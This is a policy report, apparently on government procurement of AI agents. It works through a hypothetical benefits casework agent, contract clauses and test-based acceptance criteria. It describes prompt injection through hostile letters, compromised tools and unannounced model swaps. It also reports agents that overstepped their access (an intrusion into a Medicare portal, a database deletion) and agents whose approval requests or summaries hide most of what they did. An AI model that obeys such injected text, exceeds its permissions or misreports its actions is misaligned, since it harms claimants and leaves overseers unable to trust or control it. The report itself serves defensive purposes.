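A contractor can demonstrate compliance through its agreements with subcontractors, their attestations (signed statements that something is true) and records of its own due diligence. Legal 500 adds that existing audit reports, certificates and materials from FedRAMP, the federal programme that authorises cloud services, can serve as evidence. Like the compliance documents in the AI Agent Index, these do not show what the agent does with a hostile letter.

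Will reports that the government reserves the right to run automated assessments of the model for bias, truthfulness, safety and other factors it chooses, and to suspend use of the model at any time. The right to suspend lets an agency that discovers a successful attack stop the agent without first proving a breach of contract. The right to assess is less useful if the government tests only the model, because such a test would miss the address tool. The duties that Legal 500 and MeriTalk list for the contractor do not include testing the agent against hostile text, limiting its permissions or supplying a bill of materials.

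The clause is more useful on oversight. MeriTalk reports that it requires the product to give the government "commercially reasonable means" of human oversight, intervention and traceability. If the system works through intermediate steps, such as retrieving documents or calling tools, it must provide an audit trail and a summary of the steps it records, with the summary available both on screen and through a programming interface. For the casework agent, the summary could show the caseworker that a letter about one claim had led the agent to open another claimant's file. It would also help the caseworker notice, before approving a draft, that the agent has already changed an address.

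However, the duty covers a summary of the steps the system records, so a vendor that records little could provide a short summary. Mondaq also notes that the final clause excludes metadata and logs from its definition of "Data Outputs", one of the two types of government data. An agency that expects to investigate an incident should therefore not assume it owns the detailed log of tool calls. The contract should specify what the log contains, how long the vendor keeps it and how quickly the agency can get a copy.

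### Changes, incidents and the end of the contract

The clause sets deadlines for several kinds of notice. The table combines those reported by Legal 500 and Will.

| Event | When the contractor must notify the government |
|---|---|
| A material change, such as adding or replacing a model | 30 days beforehand |
| The model's provider announces that it will withdraw the model | Within 5 business days of the provider's notice |
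| A material change that makes output more biased, weakens safety guardrails or degrades performance | Within 7 days |
| A material violation of the clause | Within 72 hours of learning of it |
| A security incident that may affect government data | Within 72 hours of discovery, then daily until resolved |

Thirty days is long enough to repeat an acceptance test on a new model before the agency uses it on claimants' letters. The clause has separate rules for emergency changes, which a supplier may need to make to fix a dangerous flaw quickly. It is less clear how the 30 days apply to other parts of an agent. A new tool or a change in the harness can create as much risk as a new model, and a connected MCP server can change its tools during a conversation. An agency that wants notice of such changes should list them as material changes in the contract.

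In 2026, OpenAI took at least 29 days after recording the intrusion into Australia's Medicare statistics portal to email the agency concerned, much longer than the 72-hour limit for incidents. A 72-hour clause would not have helped, because the portal's operator was not buying the agent and had no contract to enforce.

The final clause might leave customers with a gap in incident reporting. The June draft required notice of any incident affecting a contractor that handles government data. Mondaq points out that the final clause covers incidents "affecting an LLM used in the performance of the contract" that may affect the data. Mondaq presents the change as relief from reporting supply-chain incidents that have no direct effect on government data, which is a reasonable aim. But in the Drift breach, the attacker stole access tokens and, as far as anyone has reported, never touched a language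 model. A supplier that lost the casework agent's key in the same way might argue that the incident did not affect the model. The agency can avoid this argument by also requiring the supplier to report stolen credentials.

When the contract ends, the clause requires the supplier to help export government data in open formats and then delete it. Legal 500 notes that the supplier must also delete fine-tuned model weights, search indexes, backups and other material derived from the data, and must document the deletion. The casework agent's memory includes notes on each case that contain claimants' details, so the deletion should cover it too. The benefits agency is responsible for closing the agent's service account, since the account is in the agency's own case system.

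Most of the clause's other provisions protect data. Contractors may not train models on government data without express authorisation, and must keep it separate from other customers' data. ExecutiveGov's *GSA Memo Sets Data Safeguarding Rules for Contractor LLMs* (2026) also mentions encrypted transmission and audit logging. These measures help protect against leaks from the supplier's side. Encryption doesn't prevent an attack by letter, in which the agent uses its legitimate access inside an approved system.

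One provision of the clause overrides any conflicting terms of service from the supplier, including terms that a user accepts with a click. The supplier therefore could not use its standard terms to reserve the right to replace the model without notice.

### Documentation for neutrality

American rules do require suppliers to document how a model behaves, though for a different purpose. OMB's December 2025 memorandum M-26-04 requires agencies to include "unbiased AI" principles in their purchases of language models. MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI* describes how the Department of Defense applies this requirement. Contractors may have to provide documents about the model or system, an acceptable use policy and a way to report outputs that seem to break the principles. For riskier uses, officials may also ask about training, evaluations and safeguards.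 A contractor has 15 business days to respond to a written notice of an apparent violation, and the department can treat failure to correct the problem as a breach of a material contract term.

This procedure could work just as well for security. It requires more documents as the risk increases, gives the buyer a way to report a bad result, and sets a deadline and a consequence. A buyer could ask whether the agent obeys instructions in a letter instead of whether a model is neutral, but 15 business days would be far too long to wait if an agent were sending claimants' letters to strangers.

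National security purchases also have their own framework. A presidential memorandum dated 5 June 2026 established it, according to Hogan Lovells' *Executive Order on Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).

### Control overlays for agents

US federal agencies select protections for their systems from NIST's Special Publication 800-53, a catalogue of security controls. A control overlay adapts that selection to one kind of system. NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* describes overlays as fully specified sets of controls, enhancements and supplementary guidance, produced by tailoring a standard baseline.

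The catalogue's least privilege control already applies to software that acts for a user as well as to people, but an official would have to work out what it means for an agent. An overlay for agents could spell this out. For example, it could specify that an agent that processes letters may open only the file to which each letter belongs, and that this limit must come from the case system, not from the agent's instructions. An agency could copy these requirements into a tender, and an assessor could test them.

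No control overlay text for AI agents is available yet. NIST's August 2025 concept paper proposed one use case for single agents and another for systems of several agents. In January 2026 NIST released an annotated outline, an early discussion draft, but for predictive AI, which makes forecasts or classifications. The project's page, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, still listed both agent overlays as proposed use cases when it was updated on 20 October 2026. That update also renamed the project, because an executive order of 29 September told federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". Buyers searching for later American documents on AI agents may have to look for "SI agents".

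A tender therefore cannot require compliance with NIST's agent overlays. It could instead cite the existing controls in the catalogue and explain how they apply to the agent, an explanation the overlays would eventually provide.

### Other governments

Singapore's addendum on securing agents is voluntary, but buyers could use a tender to ask bidders which of its controls they have put in place and how they know the controls work.

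The British government's Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI, published in January 2025, is also voluntary. Its principles cover the design, development, deployment, maintenance and end of life of AI systems in general. Two provisions are particularly relevant to buyers. Developers should test models and systems before release as part of a security assessment, and an organisation that uses a poorly documented or poorly secured component should be able to justify the choice in writing. The second provision would be useful to an agency comparing bids, because many safety fields in the AI Agent Index are empty. The agency could still choose a vendor that discloses little, but it should record its reasons.

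In March 2025, a community of public buyers supported by the European Commission published an updated version of the European Union's model contractual clauses for buying AI. The full version is for systems that the EU's AI Act classifies as high-risk, and a lighter one is for other systems. Using the clauses is voluntary, but they bind the supplier once they are in a signed contract. The full version follows the Act's requirements, including risk management, technical documentation, record-keeping, human oversight and cyber security, and lets the buyer audit compliance. Like the British code, the clauses apply to AI systems in general. They are not designed around the particular problem of a tool that acts on a stranger's text, so a buyer of an agent would have to add terms to address it.

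### Comparing the documents

| Document | Legal force | Stages covered | Specific to agents? | Evidence, test or statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australian Signals Directorate and partners | Advice | All four | Yes | Recommends tests and logs; no set proof for buyers |
| OMB memorandum M-25-21 | Binds US federal agencies | Mainly deployment and operation | No | Test before use, for high-impact AI |
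| OMB memorandum M-25-22 | Binds US federal agencies | Arranged by steps of a purchase | No | Encourages tests of proposed products |
| GSA's final clause | Binds suppliers whose GSA contracts contain it | All four, to identify subcontractors | Covers them by name | Attestations and records; the government may test |
| Defense Department guidance, as MeriTalk reports it | Principles mandatory; wording adaptable | Not arranged by stage | No | Documents on truthfulness and neutrality |
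| NIST overlays for agents | None yet | Not settled | Yes | Not settled |
| Singapore's addendum | Voluntary | Whole life cycle | Yes | Recommends controls |
| British code of practice | Voluntary | Five, with end of life separate | No | Security test before release |
| EU model clauses, full version | Binding once in a contract | Development to operation | No | Documents, with a right to audit |

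Buyers do not yet have an official procurement checklist for agents that they can attach to a tender. Among these documents, the ones that describe an agent's weaknesses in most detail are advisory, while the binding ones mostly concern data, documents and notices. Outside bodies have proposed ways to fill the gap.

The Five Eyes guidance recommends that a person approve high-impact actions, M-25-21 may require a test before use, and GSA's clause requires the supplier to provide reasonable means of human oversight. For the address tool, a vendor could satisfy all of these with an approval button that a thief with the agent's key could bypass. To rule this out before acceptance, the agency would have to require the supplier to send an unapproved change through the agent's own connection and show that the case system rejects it.

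## What suppliers, experts and public buyers report

Official documents set out what governments would like from suppliers. Consultations, surveys and interviews give the views of the people who would have to carry it out, such as vendors, security specialists and purchasing staff. These people know their own work well, but most also want a sale, lighter rules or a larger budget. Their reports are good evidence of what they find difficult or expensive, but much weaker evidence of how often agents cause harm.

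### NIST's consultation

NIST consulted on agent security from January to 9 March 2026. It particularly invited replies from developers, organisations that deploy agents, and security researchers. It asked about threats, security practices, how to assess agents, how to limit and monitor the environments they run in, and what government and researchers should do next, but it asked nothing about procurement.

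Cybersecurity Dive reported that more than 930 organisations and individuals had sent NIST comments. Wallsten and Lam (2026), in *Securing AI Agent Systems*, a digest from the Technology Policy Institute in Washington, put the number of substantive comments at over 80. The smaller number is a better guide to how much expert opinion NIST received, though it depends on what Wallsten and Lam considered substantive. The commenters they list are AI developers, security and identity companies, defence contractors, banks, trade associations, universities, think tanks and one government agency, the California Privacy Protection Agency. The list therefore gives little idea of what public buyers think.

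The question closest to a buyer's needs was 3(c), on what documentation model developers should give the companies that build agents on their models. NIST asked respondents who were short of time to prioritize nine questions, and 3(c) was not one of them. Wallsten and Lam's record of who answered each question doesn't show OpenAI, Anthropic or Google addressing it, although nearly all the products in the 2025 AI Agent Index depend on these companies' models. The three companies may discuss the subject elsewhere in their comments.

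*Recommendations for Securing and Promoting AI Agents* (Hayum, Egan and Withers, 2026), from the think tank Center for a New American Security, proposes that a developer that runs its model as an online service could cryptographically sign each response to prove which model and version produced it. If the vendor passed these signatures on, the benefits agency could tell when someone had replaced the model behind its casework agent. The developer couldn't vouch for the harness, tools or standing instructions that another company had added, so the agency would still need separate evidence about those.

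### Points of agreement

NIST published its own summary of the comments in May as report AI 800-5, *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026). Respondents widely agreed that agents present new threats, that security worries are holding back adoption, and that the basic principles of cyber security still apply but need adapting. They wanted the government to offer guidance on implementation, help organisations share information and promote standards.

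Wallsten and Lam report that the most common request, from Amazon, Microsoft and many others, was for NIST to extend its existing frameworks to agents instead of creating a new one. Many respondents, including CrowdStrike and the AI search company Perplexity, wanted at least one control outside the model that enforces a fixed rule, because they don't trust a model to refuse every hostile instruction. Respondents most often recommended least privilege, isolation of the agent from other systems, and controls that operate while the agent runs.

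This agreement is reassuring, but it is weaker evidence than the number of respondents suggests. Some respondents cited the same experiments with adaptive attacks, so their comments add no new evidence on that point. Large suppliers also benefit from extending existing frameworks, because they already have staff and paperwork for them.

Some respondents agreed about the problem but wanted different remedies. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, wants to combine fixed rules with defences that reason about what an agent is doing. In *FMF Response to CAISI RFI on Agentic Security* (2026), it also acknowledges "significant gaps" in guidance on how organisations should grant agents access to tools. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, agrees in *security considerations for artificial intelligence agents* that restricting a model's behaviour is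 not enough for highly capable agents. But it would reserve the most powerful hacking capabilities for users with suitable credentials, which would not help protect an agent that answers letters.

Companies also tended to recommend what they sell, as some of the comments in Wallsten and Lam's digest illustrate.

| Respondent | Main business | What it emphasised |
|---|---|---|
| Okta | Managing logins and identities | Treating agents as "first-class digital identities" |
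| GoDaddy | Internet domain names | A naming service for agents, based on domain names |
| Splunk | Collecting and searching logs | Better standards for logging and monitoring |
| Docusign | Electronic signatures and contracts | A human checkpoint before, for example, a $1 million contract renewal |
| Cognition AI | Programming agents | Isolation in virtual machines instead of containers |

A commercial interest doesn't make a recommendation wrong. Cognition, for instance, argues that containers share the core of the host's operating system and virtual machines do not, which a buyer's engineers can check. It is harder to correct for a source's choice of which risks to emphasize. The OpenID Foundation (2026), which develops login standards, calls the sharing of people's credentials with agents the most pressing threat today. Its reasoning is sound, since when an agent uses an employee's password,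 the logs record the agent's actions as the employee's. The thefts from Drift's customers and the deletion at PocketOS also involved credentials, but neither incident shows that sharing people's credentials with agents does more harm than other misuse of keys.

The casework agent has its own service account, so the benefits agency can already tell its actions from a caseworker's. But the account would not show which letter led to a particular change of address. A supplier could meet the identity companies' main demand and still leave an investigator with little evidence of what caused the change.

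### Incidents without an intruder

The US definition of a cyber security incident centres on events that endanger the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information "without lawful authority". Anthropic (2026) raised a problem with this definition that matters to anyone drafting a contract. In its example, an agent with no access to the personnel system works out employees' salaries from budget documents, public information and offer letters in shared storage. Because the agent has permission to read all of these documents, there may be no incident under the definition. Microsoft made a similar objection, according to Wallsten and Lam.

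The casework agent could do the same by finding a hidden claimant's address in a relative's file. If the contract required the vendor to report only "unauthorised access", the vendor could argue that it had nothing to report. The agency would do better to define an incident by its effect, such as the disclosure of a protected address, whatever permissions the agent had. Anthropic describes such cases as failures in which "nothing malfunctioned". That description also suits Anthropic as a model developer, because it draws attention away from the model's judgement.

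ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants in a May 2026 NIST workshop also called for stronger contract terms on incident notices and vendors' responsibilities. More than 400 people from government, industry, universities and civil society attended. They warned that isolating one computer may not stop a compromised agent that has access to several services, and that investigators may be unable to reproduce an incident because a model can respond differently each time. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST is considering separate guidance for harm from misuse, malfunction or unintended actions, alongside an update for cyber security incidents.

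If investigators can't reproduce an incident, they depend on records made at the time. Hayum and colleagues note that many business customers want their supplier to keep no inputs or outputs, for privacy. They suggest that suppliers voluntarily keep data about an agent's behaviour for at least perhaps 30 days, with restricted access. That may be too short, since OpenAI took up to 54 days to record its agent's intrusion into the Australian Medicare portal. A benefits agency would have to weigh a longer period against the risk of keeping more of its claimants' details on a supplier's servers. However, a log of which tools ran and when need not include the text of the letters.

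### Mandatory or voluntary rules

Trade associations mostly asked for voluntary guidance. CCIA (2026), which represents computer and communications companies, argues that overly prescriptive or blanket rules could hamper useful agents without meaningfully improving security. Cybersecurity Dive reports that two banking associations asked NIST for technology-neutral guidance that each firm can adapt to its own risks. Anthropic warned that prescriptive rules could lock in particular designs before anyone knows which work best.

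TechNet, another trade association, offered aviation as a model. It said aviation regulators set outcome standards based on risk and left manufacturers free to choose a design. This approach is hard to apply to agents because it requires measurable outcomes, and Anthropic writes that there is no agreed way to measure how much agent security is improving. Princeton researchers argued in their comment that critical infrastructure needs reliability of between 99.9% and 99.999%. At those levels, an agent that takes 5,000 actions a day would fail between five times a day and once every 20 days. However, reliability in ordinary work does not show how an agent responds to an attacker.

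For a few controls, though, an agency can specify an outcome without solving the larger problem of measurement. For example, a case system either rejects an unapproved change of address or doesn't, so the agency can require that it does and let the vendor decide how.

Wallsten and Lam think the choice between voluntary and mandatory rules matters less than the trade associations suppose, because a voluntary NIST standard can become the courts' benchmark for reasonable care, a condition for insurance, or a requirement for selling to the federal government. This is a prediction about future agent standards, but buyers can already make voluntary documents binding, as with the EU's model clauses.

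The App Association (ACT) was the only respondent to raise the effect on competition directly, warning that standards written for companies with enormous computing resources could shut out small developers. Wallsten and Lam take the concern seriously but doubt that any one company can currently dictate the rules, because respondents work on many different parts of an agent. They are more worried about the choice of a technical standard, especially for agents' identities, since the company whose design NIST adopts could gain a lasting advantage. A public buyer can avoid adding to this problem by not naming a product or scheme, and instead asking bidders to show that they can trace every action to an agent and quickly cut off its access.

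### A bill of materials and least agency as conditions of purchase

The most direct proposals for procurement came from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank concerned mainly with national security. FDD's *Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) recommends that the Commerce Department require every agency to make an AI bill of materials a condition of purchase. The bill of materials would show officials where a model's data came from, which earlier models it derives from and which other companies' work it includes.

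FDD's main example is a model trained on data under strong Chinese state influence, which could reproduce censorship and propaganda. A bill of materials might reveal such a source, but not a few hundred poisoned examples in an otherwise reputable dataset. The proposed requirement would probably have to come from the Office of Management and Budget, rather than the Department of Commerce, to apply to every agency.

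FDD also wants "least agency" to become a formal procurement standard. The principle comes from OWASP's list of risks for agents and means that an agent should have only as much autonomy as its authorised task requires. Least privilege, by contrast, limits what an agent can reach. If the integrator restricted the casework agent to the file that each letter concerns, the agent would have much less access but could still act on a forged notice of a move. To apply the principle, the agency would ask whether the agent needs to change addresses itself or could just propose changes for a caseworker to make.

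FDD offers little evidence for how much these measures would help. It says most agent failures occur because someone allowed the agent to do too much. Several of the best-documented incidents fit that description, but FDD gives no count. Its testing proposals are easier to put into practice. It recommends testing an agent when an agency first authorises it and again after significant changes to the model or configuration. The tests would cover prompt injection, tool misuse, memory poisoning and attacks that spread between agents. FDD also proposes a national testing service, perhaps with the Department of Energy's laboratories, for agencies without their own specialists. A small benefits agency would need such a service because it is unlikely to employ anyone who can write adaptive attacks.

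### How much human approval is feasible

ServiceNow, Intuit and others told NIST that human oversight should increase with an agent's autonomy and the stakes of its actions. There is less agreement on how often to interrupt an agent. Anthropic argues that if a person has to approve every action, much of the saving disappears and the person might as well do the task. It prefers people to set the direction, review results and intervene when something goes wrong. Anthropic sells agents and gains when customers give them more independence, but the time spent on approvals does reduce the saving.

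Suppose the casework agent makes 5,000 tool calls a day and a caseworker needs 30 seconds to check each one. The checks would take almost 42 hours a day, or the full working time of more than five people. If caseworkers checked only the 200 calls that changed an address, and each check took a minute, the checks would take 3 hours and 20 minutes a day. The agency could staff the second arrangement, even if the first would defeat the purpose of buying an agent.

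Checking a few of an agent's actions helps only if someone has chosen the right ones. Hayum and colleagues warn that an agent that takes 50 actions and presents three for approval creates an "illusion of oversight". An agent that decides when to ask may ask about the wrong things, and its summary may leave out most of what it did. Hayum and colleagues recommend written criteria for when a person must authorise an action, and want developers to build safe criteria into their products as defaults because most users won't configure their own.

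US officials disagreed about human oversight of AI agents at a conference in Washington on 21 October 2026 (MeriTalk, 2026). Ajay Phogat, a senior adviser at Customs and Border Protection, said that a human always has to be in the loop. Rudolf Rojas, who leads security work on IT programmes at the Department of Agriculture, doubted that agencies could keep a person involved at every step, given cutbacks and limited contract support. He would let agents with restricted privileges do the work and report back, under continuous monitoring.

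The two positions may be closer than they sound. A person can be "in the loop" without approving every step, and Rojas did not trust agents completely, saying he would not want to give one his own privileges. The disagreement matters most for an action like changing an address, which staff would like to automate because it is routine, but shouldn't because it is occasionally dangerous. Monitoring after the event would find a false address too late if a letter had already gone out.

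Rojas's remark about cutbacks is also a warning to buyers that an agency can promise human approval during procurement and later lack the staff to provide it. The shortage delays changes of address if the case system enforces approval, but if approval is only an office procedure, caseworkers may approve everything without looking. Felipe Fernandez, who was on the same panel and works for the security vendor Fortinet Federal, recommended a gateway outside the agent that monitors its inputs and outputs, and a "kill switch" that the responsible employees can use. Both could limit the damage, but someone would still have to judge whether a claimant has really moved.

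### Surveys of incidents

IT Brew reports that 65% of enterprises in a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, had at least one incident involving an agent, with consequences such as data exposure, disruption and financial loss. IT Brew does not give the sample size or explain how the survey defined an incident, and the experts it quotes alongside the figure work for security companies.

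The figure is the share of responding organisations that had at least one incident. A company with thousands of agents and one small mistake counts the same as a company with one agent that fails every week, so the figure doesn't show the risk per agent. Companies that have had incidents may be more willing to answer such a survey, but companies that monitor their agents poorly may report none because they haven't noticed any.

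By contrast, Anthropic wrote in a March 2026 comment that the threats it describes come from its own research and authorised attacks, not from observed incidents, and that most attackers still earn more from phishing and ransomware. The survey and the comment can both be accurate if many of the surveyed incidents were mistakes by agents or ordinary permission faults, and few were deliberate attacks on models. That would give a benefits agency another reason to start with permissions. Anthropic also expects attacks to become more common as agents gain access to more valuable data, so a low rate in early 2026 is a poor guide to the risk over a contract of several years.

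### How public bodies buy AI in practice

Checklists help only with the purchases they are used for. In *AI Procurement Checklists* (2024), Zick, Kortz and colleagues examined two already in use, Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making and the World Economic Forum's *AI Procurement in a Box*, and drew on the experience of officials in Brazil, Canada and Singapore. They found that checklists can miss low-cost purchases, AI that a supplier adds to another product, and systems that an agency builds itself.

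Johnson, Silva and colleagues interviewed 18 employees in seven American cities for *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (2024). The cities' established purchasing routines predated their concerns about AI, and they acquired much of their AI outside the conventional process. Without a tender, officials lose the usual opportunity to question the supplier and negotiate terms.

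Both studies rely on what officials told researchers, and officials who agree to discuss AI governance may be more interested in it than their colleagues. Eighteen people cannot represent thousands of local governments. The studies also concern AI in general and appeared before agents were common in offices. But there is reason to believe the interviewees, because they had no product to sell and described gaps in their own organisations' procedures.

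The gaps are probably wider for agents. The benefits agency might already license an office suite whose supplier adds an agent that can read mail and edit files. A caseworker might start a free trial, or build an agent on a platform that the agency bought for something else. None of these would necessarily lead to a tender, so the software may gain access to claimants' letters without procurement staff knowing. To catch these cases, an agency has to start its review when software becomes able to act on its systems, whether or not any money changes hands. The IT staff who grant permissions are more likely than purchasing staff to notice when this happens.

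### Whether checklists improve security

No published study appears to measure whether procurement checklists reduce security incidents, for agents or for AI in general. The consultation records which controls respondents favour, and the interviews describe how officials use or bypass a process. Neither compares outcomes at agencies with and without a checklist.

Comparing incidents at agencies that use a checklist with those at agencies that don't would be difficult. Agencies that adopt a checklist may also have more security staff, so fewer incidents there might have nothing to do with the checklist. They may also monitor their systems better and discover more incidents, which would make the checklist look harmful. Serious incidents are so rare in any single agency that researchers would need to study many agencies over several years, and the products would change during that time.

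An experiment on the purchasing process would be quicker. Researchers could give evaluation teams the documents and a trial version of an agent with known flaws, such as a key that opens every file or an approval step that the agent can bypass. Half the teams would use the checklist and half would follow their normal routine. The researchers would then count how many flaws each group found, how many harmless features it rejected and how long it took. This would show whether the checklist's questions help officials find the weaknesses they are supposed to find, but not how many attacks the checklist prevents.

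## Deriving a procurement checklist from the stage analysis: a worked example

The threat table for the casework agent lists eight threats and a main control for each, but an official cannot copy a control straight into a tender. "Approval of changes" could mean a button in the vendor's software or a rule in the agency's case system, and a bidder with either could claim to comply. Turning a row of the table into a purchase requirement takes seven steps:

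1. Describe the threat as an event the agency wants to prevent.
2. Choose a control that would prevent the event or limit the damage.
3. Name the party that is able to apply the control.
4. Decide what evidence the agency can demand.
5. Set a pass condition that someone who took no part in the negotiations could apply.
6. Write a contract term that keeps the control in place after acceptance.
7. List the events that make the result out of date and require a new check.

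Naming the party that can apply a control often changes which control the agency chooses. If only the model developer can apply a control, and the developer has no contract with the agency, the agency needs another control that it or its supplier can apply.

The resulting checklist is an illustration written for this report. No government has issued it and no agency has tried it. Its numbers, such as 300 test letters, are examples that a real buyer would have to adjust.

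### The authority statement

The checklist begins with a description of what the agent can do. In September 2026, Gleb Tsipursky proposed in FedScoop that every agent a federal agency buys should come with an "authority statement". It would list the agent's credentials, network reach, code-execution rights, data access, ability to communicate with outsiders, and actions it can take without human approval.

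FedScoop's *The zero-trust controls federal agencies need for autonomous AI*, a commentary by Duncan Greatwood of Xage, suggests two useful additions: how long the agent keeps its authority and how quickly someone can revoke it. Xage sells security products, but a buyer can check both points without buying them.

| Item | As the vendor offers the agent | As the agency would accept it |
|---|---|---|
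| Credentials | One service account, with its key in a configuration file | The agent's own account, with keys that expire within an hour |
| Network reach | Letter queue, case system and model developer's servers; nothing blocks other connections | Only those three destinations |
| Code execution | None | None |
| Data access | Every case file, the agency's guidance and all notes in memory | The case that staff registered for the letter, notes on that case, and the guidance |
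| Outside communication | Sends prompts to the model developer; caseworkers send the letters | The same, with limits on what the developer may keep |
| Actions without approval | Change any address, write notes, create drafts | Propose an address, write notes, create drafts |
| Duration and revocation | Until someone closes the account | Until the contract ends; the agency can disable the account within 15 minutes |

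Tsipursky also proposes three levels of authority. Advisory systems read information and propose outputs, bounded agents take reversible actions within narrow limits, and consequential agents can take actions such as altering important records. Before an agency grants the highest level of authority, he would require an independent security evaluation, strong isolation, continuous monitoring, fast revocation of credentials and a tested plan for incidents.

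As the vendor offers it, the casework agent belongs at the highest level because it can change any claimant's address. In the accepted version, it only proposes an address, which is advisory work. Its notes still take effect without approval, but staff can correct them. Reducing the agent's authority also reduces the evidence the agency needs, which matters to a small agency that would struggle to arrange an independent evaluation.

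An authority statement can be wrong even if its author is honest. The founder of PocketOS thought he had a token for managing web domains, but it could also delete his database. The benefits agency should therefore export the list of permissions from its own case system, compare it with the statement, and then attach the statement to the contract so that any increase in the agent's authority requires the agency's written consent. IT staff can ask for the same statement before they connect an agent that did not go through a tender.

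### A hostile letter

The agency wants to prevent one person's letter from changing another person's record. It could ask for a model that ignores instructions in letters, or restrict what the case system accepts from the agent.

Koch and Wellbrock (2026), in *Beyond Task Success*, provide a test for choosing between such rules. They ask whether software can observe the event before or as it happens (O), whether the rule is clear enough to apply automatically (D), whether intervention can come early enough without defeating the task (T), and whether records can later show what happened (A). A requirement *r* is a candidate for enforcement while the agent runs if

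O(r) ∧ D(r) ∧ T(r),

where ∧ means "and". If one of these three conditions fails but A holds, the buyer has to rely mainly on checking the records afterwards.

The agency should adopt the rule "accept no address change outside the case that staff registered for the letter, and none without a caseworker's approval". The case system can enforce this rule because it receives each request before changing the record, and can compare the request's case number with the one registered for the letter and check for an approval. Staff have time to approve 200 changes a day. "Ignore instructions in letters" is not clear enough, because a genuine notice of a move is also a request to change something. The agency should treat the model's resistance to hostile text as an extra layer of protection.

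The agency owns the case system, so it can apply the rule itself with the integrator's help. The vendor only has to make the agent wait for approval and handle refusals properly.

The evidence comes from two tests on a copy of the case system with invented claimants. In the first, the supplier uses the agent's own connection to submit unapproved changes and changes to the wrong case. This tests ordinary software, so a few attempts through each possible route are enough, and a single accepted change means failure. In the second, the agency puts hostile letters in the incoming queue and counts how often the agent requests a forbidden change, including requests the case system refuses. Staff should compare the records, notes and drafts from before and after the test.

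The agent passes if it requests no forbidden change in 300 hostile letters and at least 95 of 100 genuine notices reach the approval queue with the correct address. An agent that refuses every change of address would fail the second condition. This problem is similar to what Koch and Wellbrock call "over-binding". In their example, a purchasing agent's rule blocks every supplier outside the catalogue, including one needed for a legitimate emergency purchase.

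Koch and Wellbrock also propose a minimum set of records for each action that changes something. For a change of address, these would be:

- the agent's account and the limits on its authority
- the version of the approval rule and the decision it produced
- the old address
- the proposed address and the case number
- the name of the caseworker who approved or rejected it
- the case system's transaction number
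- a link to the letter and the agent's other steps

An investigator could use these records to trace a false address back to the letter that caused it. A log entry containing only the word "approved" would not show who approved the change or what the record contained at the time. Koch and Wellbrock derived their proposals from 24 sources, ran no experiments, and acknowledge that people might classify the same requirement differently. Their list is still a practical starting point because the agency can check whether each record exists.

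The contract should require the vendor to support the approval rule in every version, keep the records for a fixed period and let the agency repeat the tests. It should also have a separate term on access to logs, because Mondaq reports that GSA's new clause lets contractors keep their rights in "service-generated data", which could include some logs. The agency should repeat the tests after any change to the model, its instructions, its tools or its permissions, and when researchers publish an attack that works on similar agents.

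### A compromised outside tool

The casework agent's letter reader includes scanning software that the vendor did not write, and the agency wants to prevent anyone from using that software to alter or copy letters.

The vendor can restrict the software to approved versions, and whoever runs the server can block unexpected connections. If the agency hosts the agent, it can set up and test the block itself. If the vendor hosts it, the agency needs the vendor to demonstrate the block and provide connection logs.

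The agency can also demand a software bill of materials. *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (Vought, 2026), a memorandum from the US Office of Management and Budget, allows federal agencies to require a current one on request. For a cloud service, it adds that the contract should specify the components in the running environment. A list made from the source code could miss software that the host added, or show a version that the vendor has since replaced.

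But a list of components can't show that a listed version is harmless. In a scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate, a customer support agent uses an outside scheduling component that nobody has properly reviewed. An attacker compromises the component, and the agent keeps relying on permission decisions it stored at start-up. The attacker can then use sensitive account functions and reach the agents that handle billing and refunds.

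This scenario suggests two tests for the letter reader. The agency can check whether the scanning software can read the service account's key, which the software does not need. The agency can also withdraw one of the agent's permissions while the agent is running and see whether the next request that needs it fails. If the request succeeds, the system is still using an old decision about access.

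The letter reader passes if every component matches an approved version, it makes no connection outside the permitted list, it cannot read the key, and withdrawing a permission takes effect at the next request. Staff should also compare the extracted text of a sample of letters with the originals. None of these tests would reveal code that stays inactive until a particular date, so the block on connections must stay in place after acceptance.

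The contract should require the vendor to provide a new component list with each release, give notice within 72 hours of learning that a component is compromised, and replace that component at its own expense. A new version, a change of maintainer or a newly reported flaw should trigger another check. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends automatically restricting an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly. Here, an attempt by the letter reader to contact an unapproved address could trigger its suspension until someone has investigated.

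### A model update after acceptance

An agent that passes every test in March may be running on a different model in April. The new model may obey hostile text that the old one resisted, or resist it but mishandle genuine letters. The agency therefore wants to keep the accepted version until the new one passes the same tests.

The model developer decides when to release and withdraw models, and the vendor or integrator tells the agency, which does the testing. This arrangement can fail if the developer tells the vendor too late. Legal 500 warns that contractors who use another company's model may depend on that company for information about changes, and advises them to put the necessary duties in their supplier agreements. The agency should ask bidders for the relevant part of that agreement. It should also require a model version number in every log entry so that it can detect unannounced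 replacements.

A promise to return to the old version may be worthless if the developer has withdrawn that version. GSA's clause then requires the contractor to make best efforts to provide the successor model, but the agency has not accepted the successor. The agency needs a fallback that does not depend on either model, such as having caseworkers answer the letters. Before acceptance, the supplier should demonstrate that the agency can switch the agent off without losing the letters in its queue.

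Dehghantanha recommends blocking a release if the rate of unsafe actions has risen for any route of attack. The rule is sensible, but small tests can make it hard to apply. Suppose the old model requests no forbidden changes in 300 hostile letters, and the new model requests two in the same 300. If the models were equally vulnerable and the two successful attacks were independent, both would still hit the new model one time in four. The agency should look at the two letters rather than rely on the totals. It should find out whether they use the same trick, test more letters that use it, and hold the update until this is settled.

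The contract should give the agency 30 days' notice of a new model and the right to reject it. GSA's clause allows seven days for reporting weakened guardrails, and in that time the agent as originally offered could make 1,400 address changes. If the case system required approval, these would only be proposals.

The agency could also test 20 hostile letters each week to look for unannounced changes. If the success rate had jumped to 15%, at least one letter would succeed about 96% of the time. If the rate had risen only to 1%, at least one would succeed about 18% of the time. A weekly test is therefore useful for detecting large changes but cannot replace the full test after an update.

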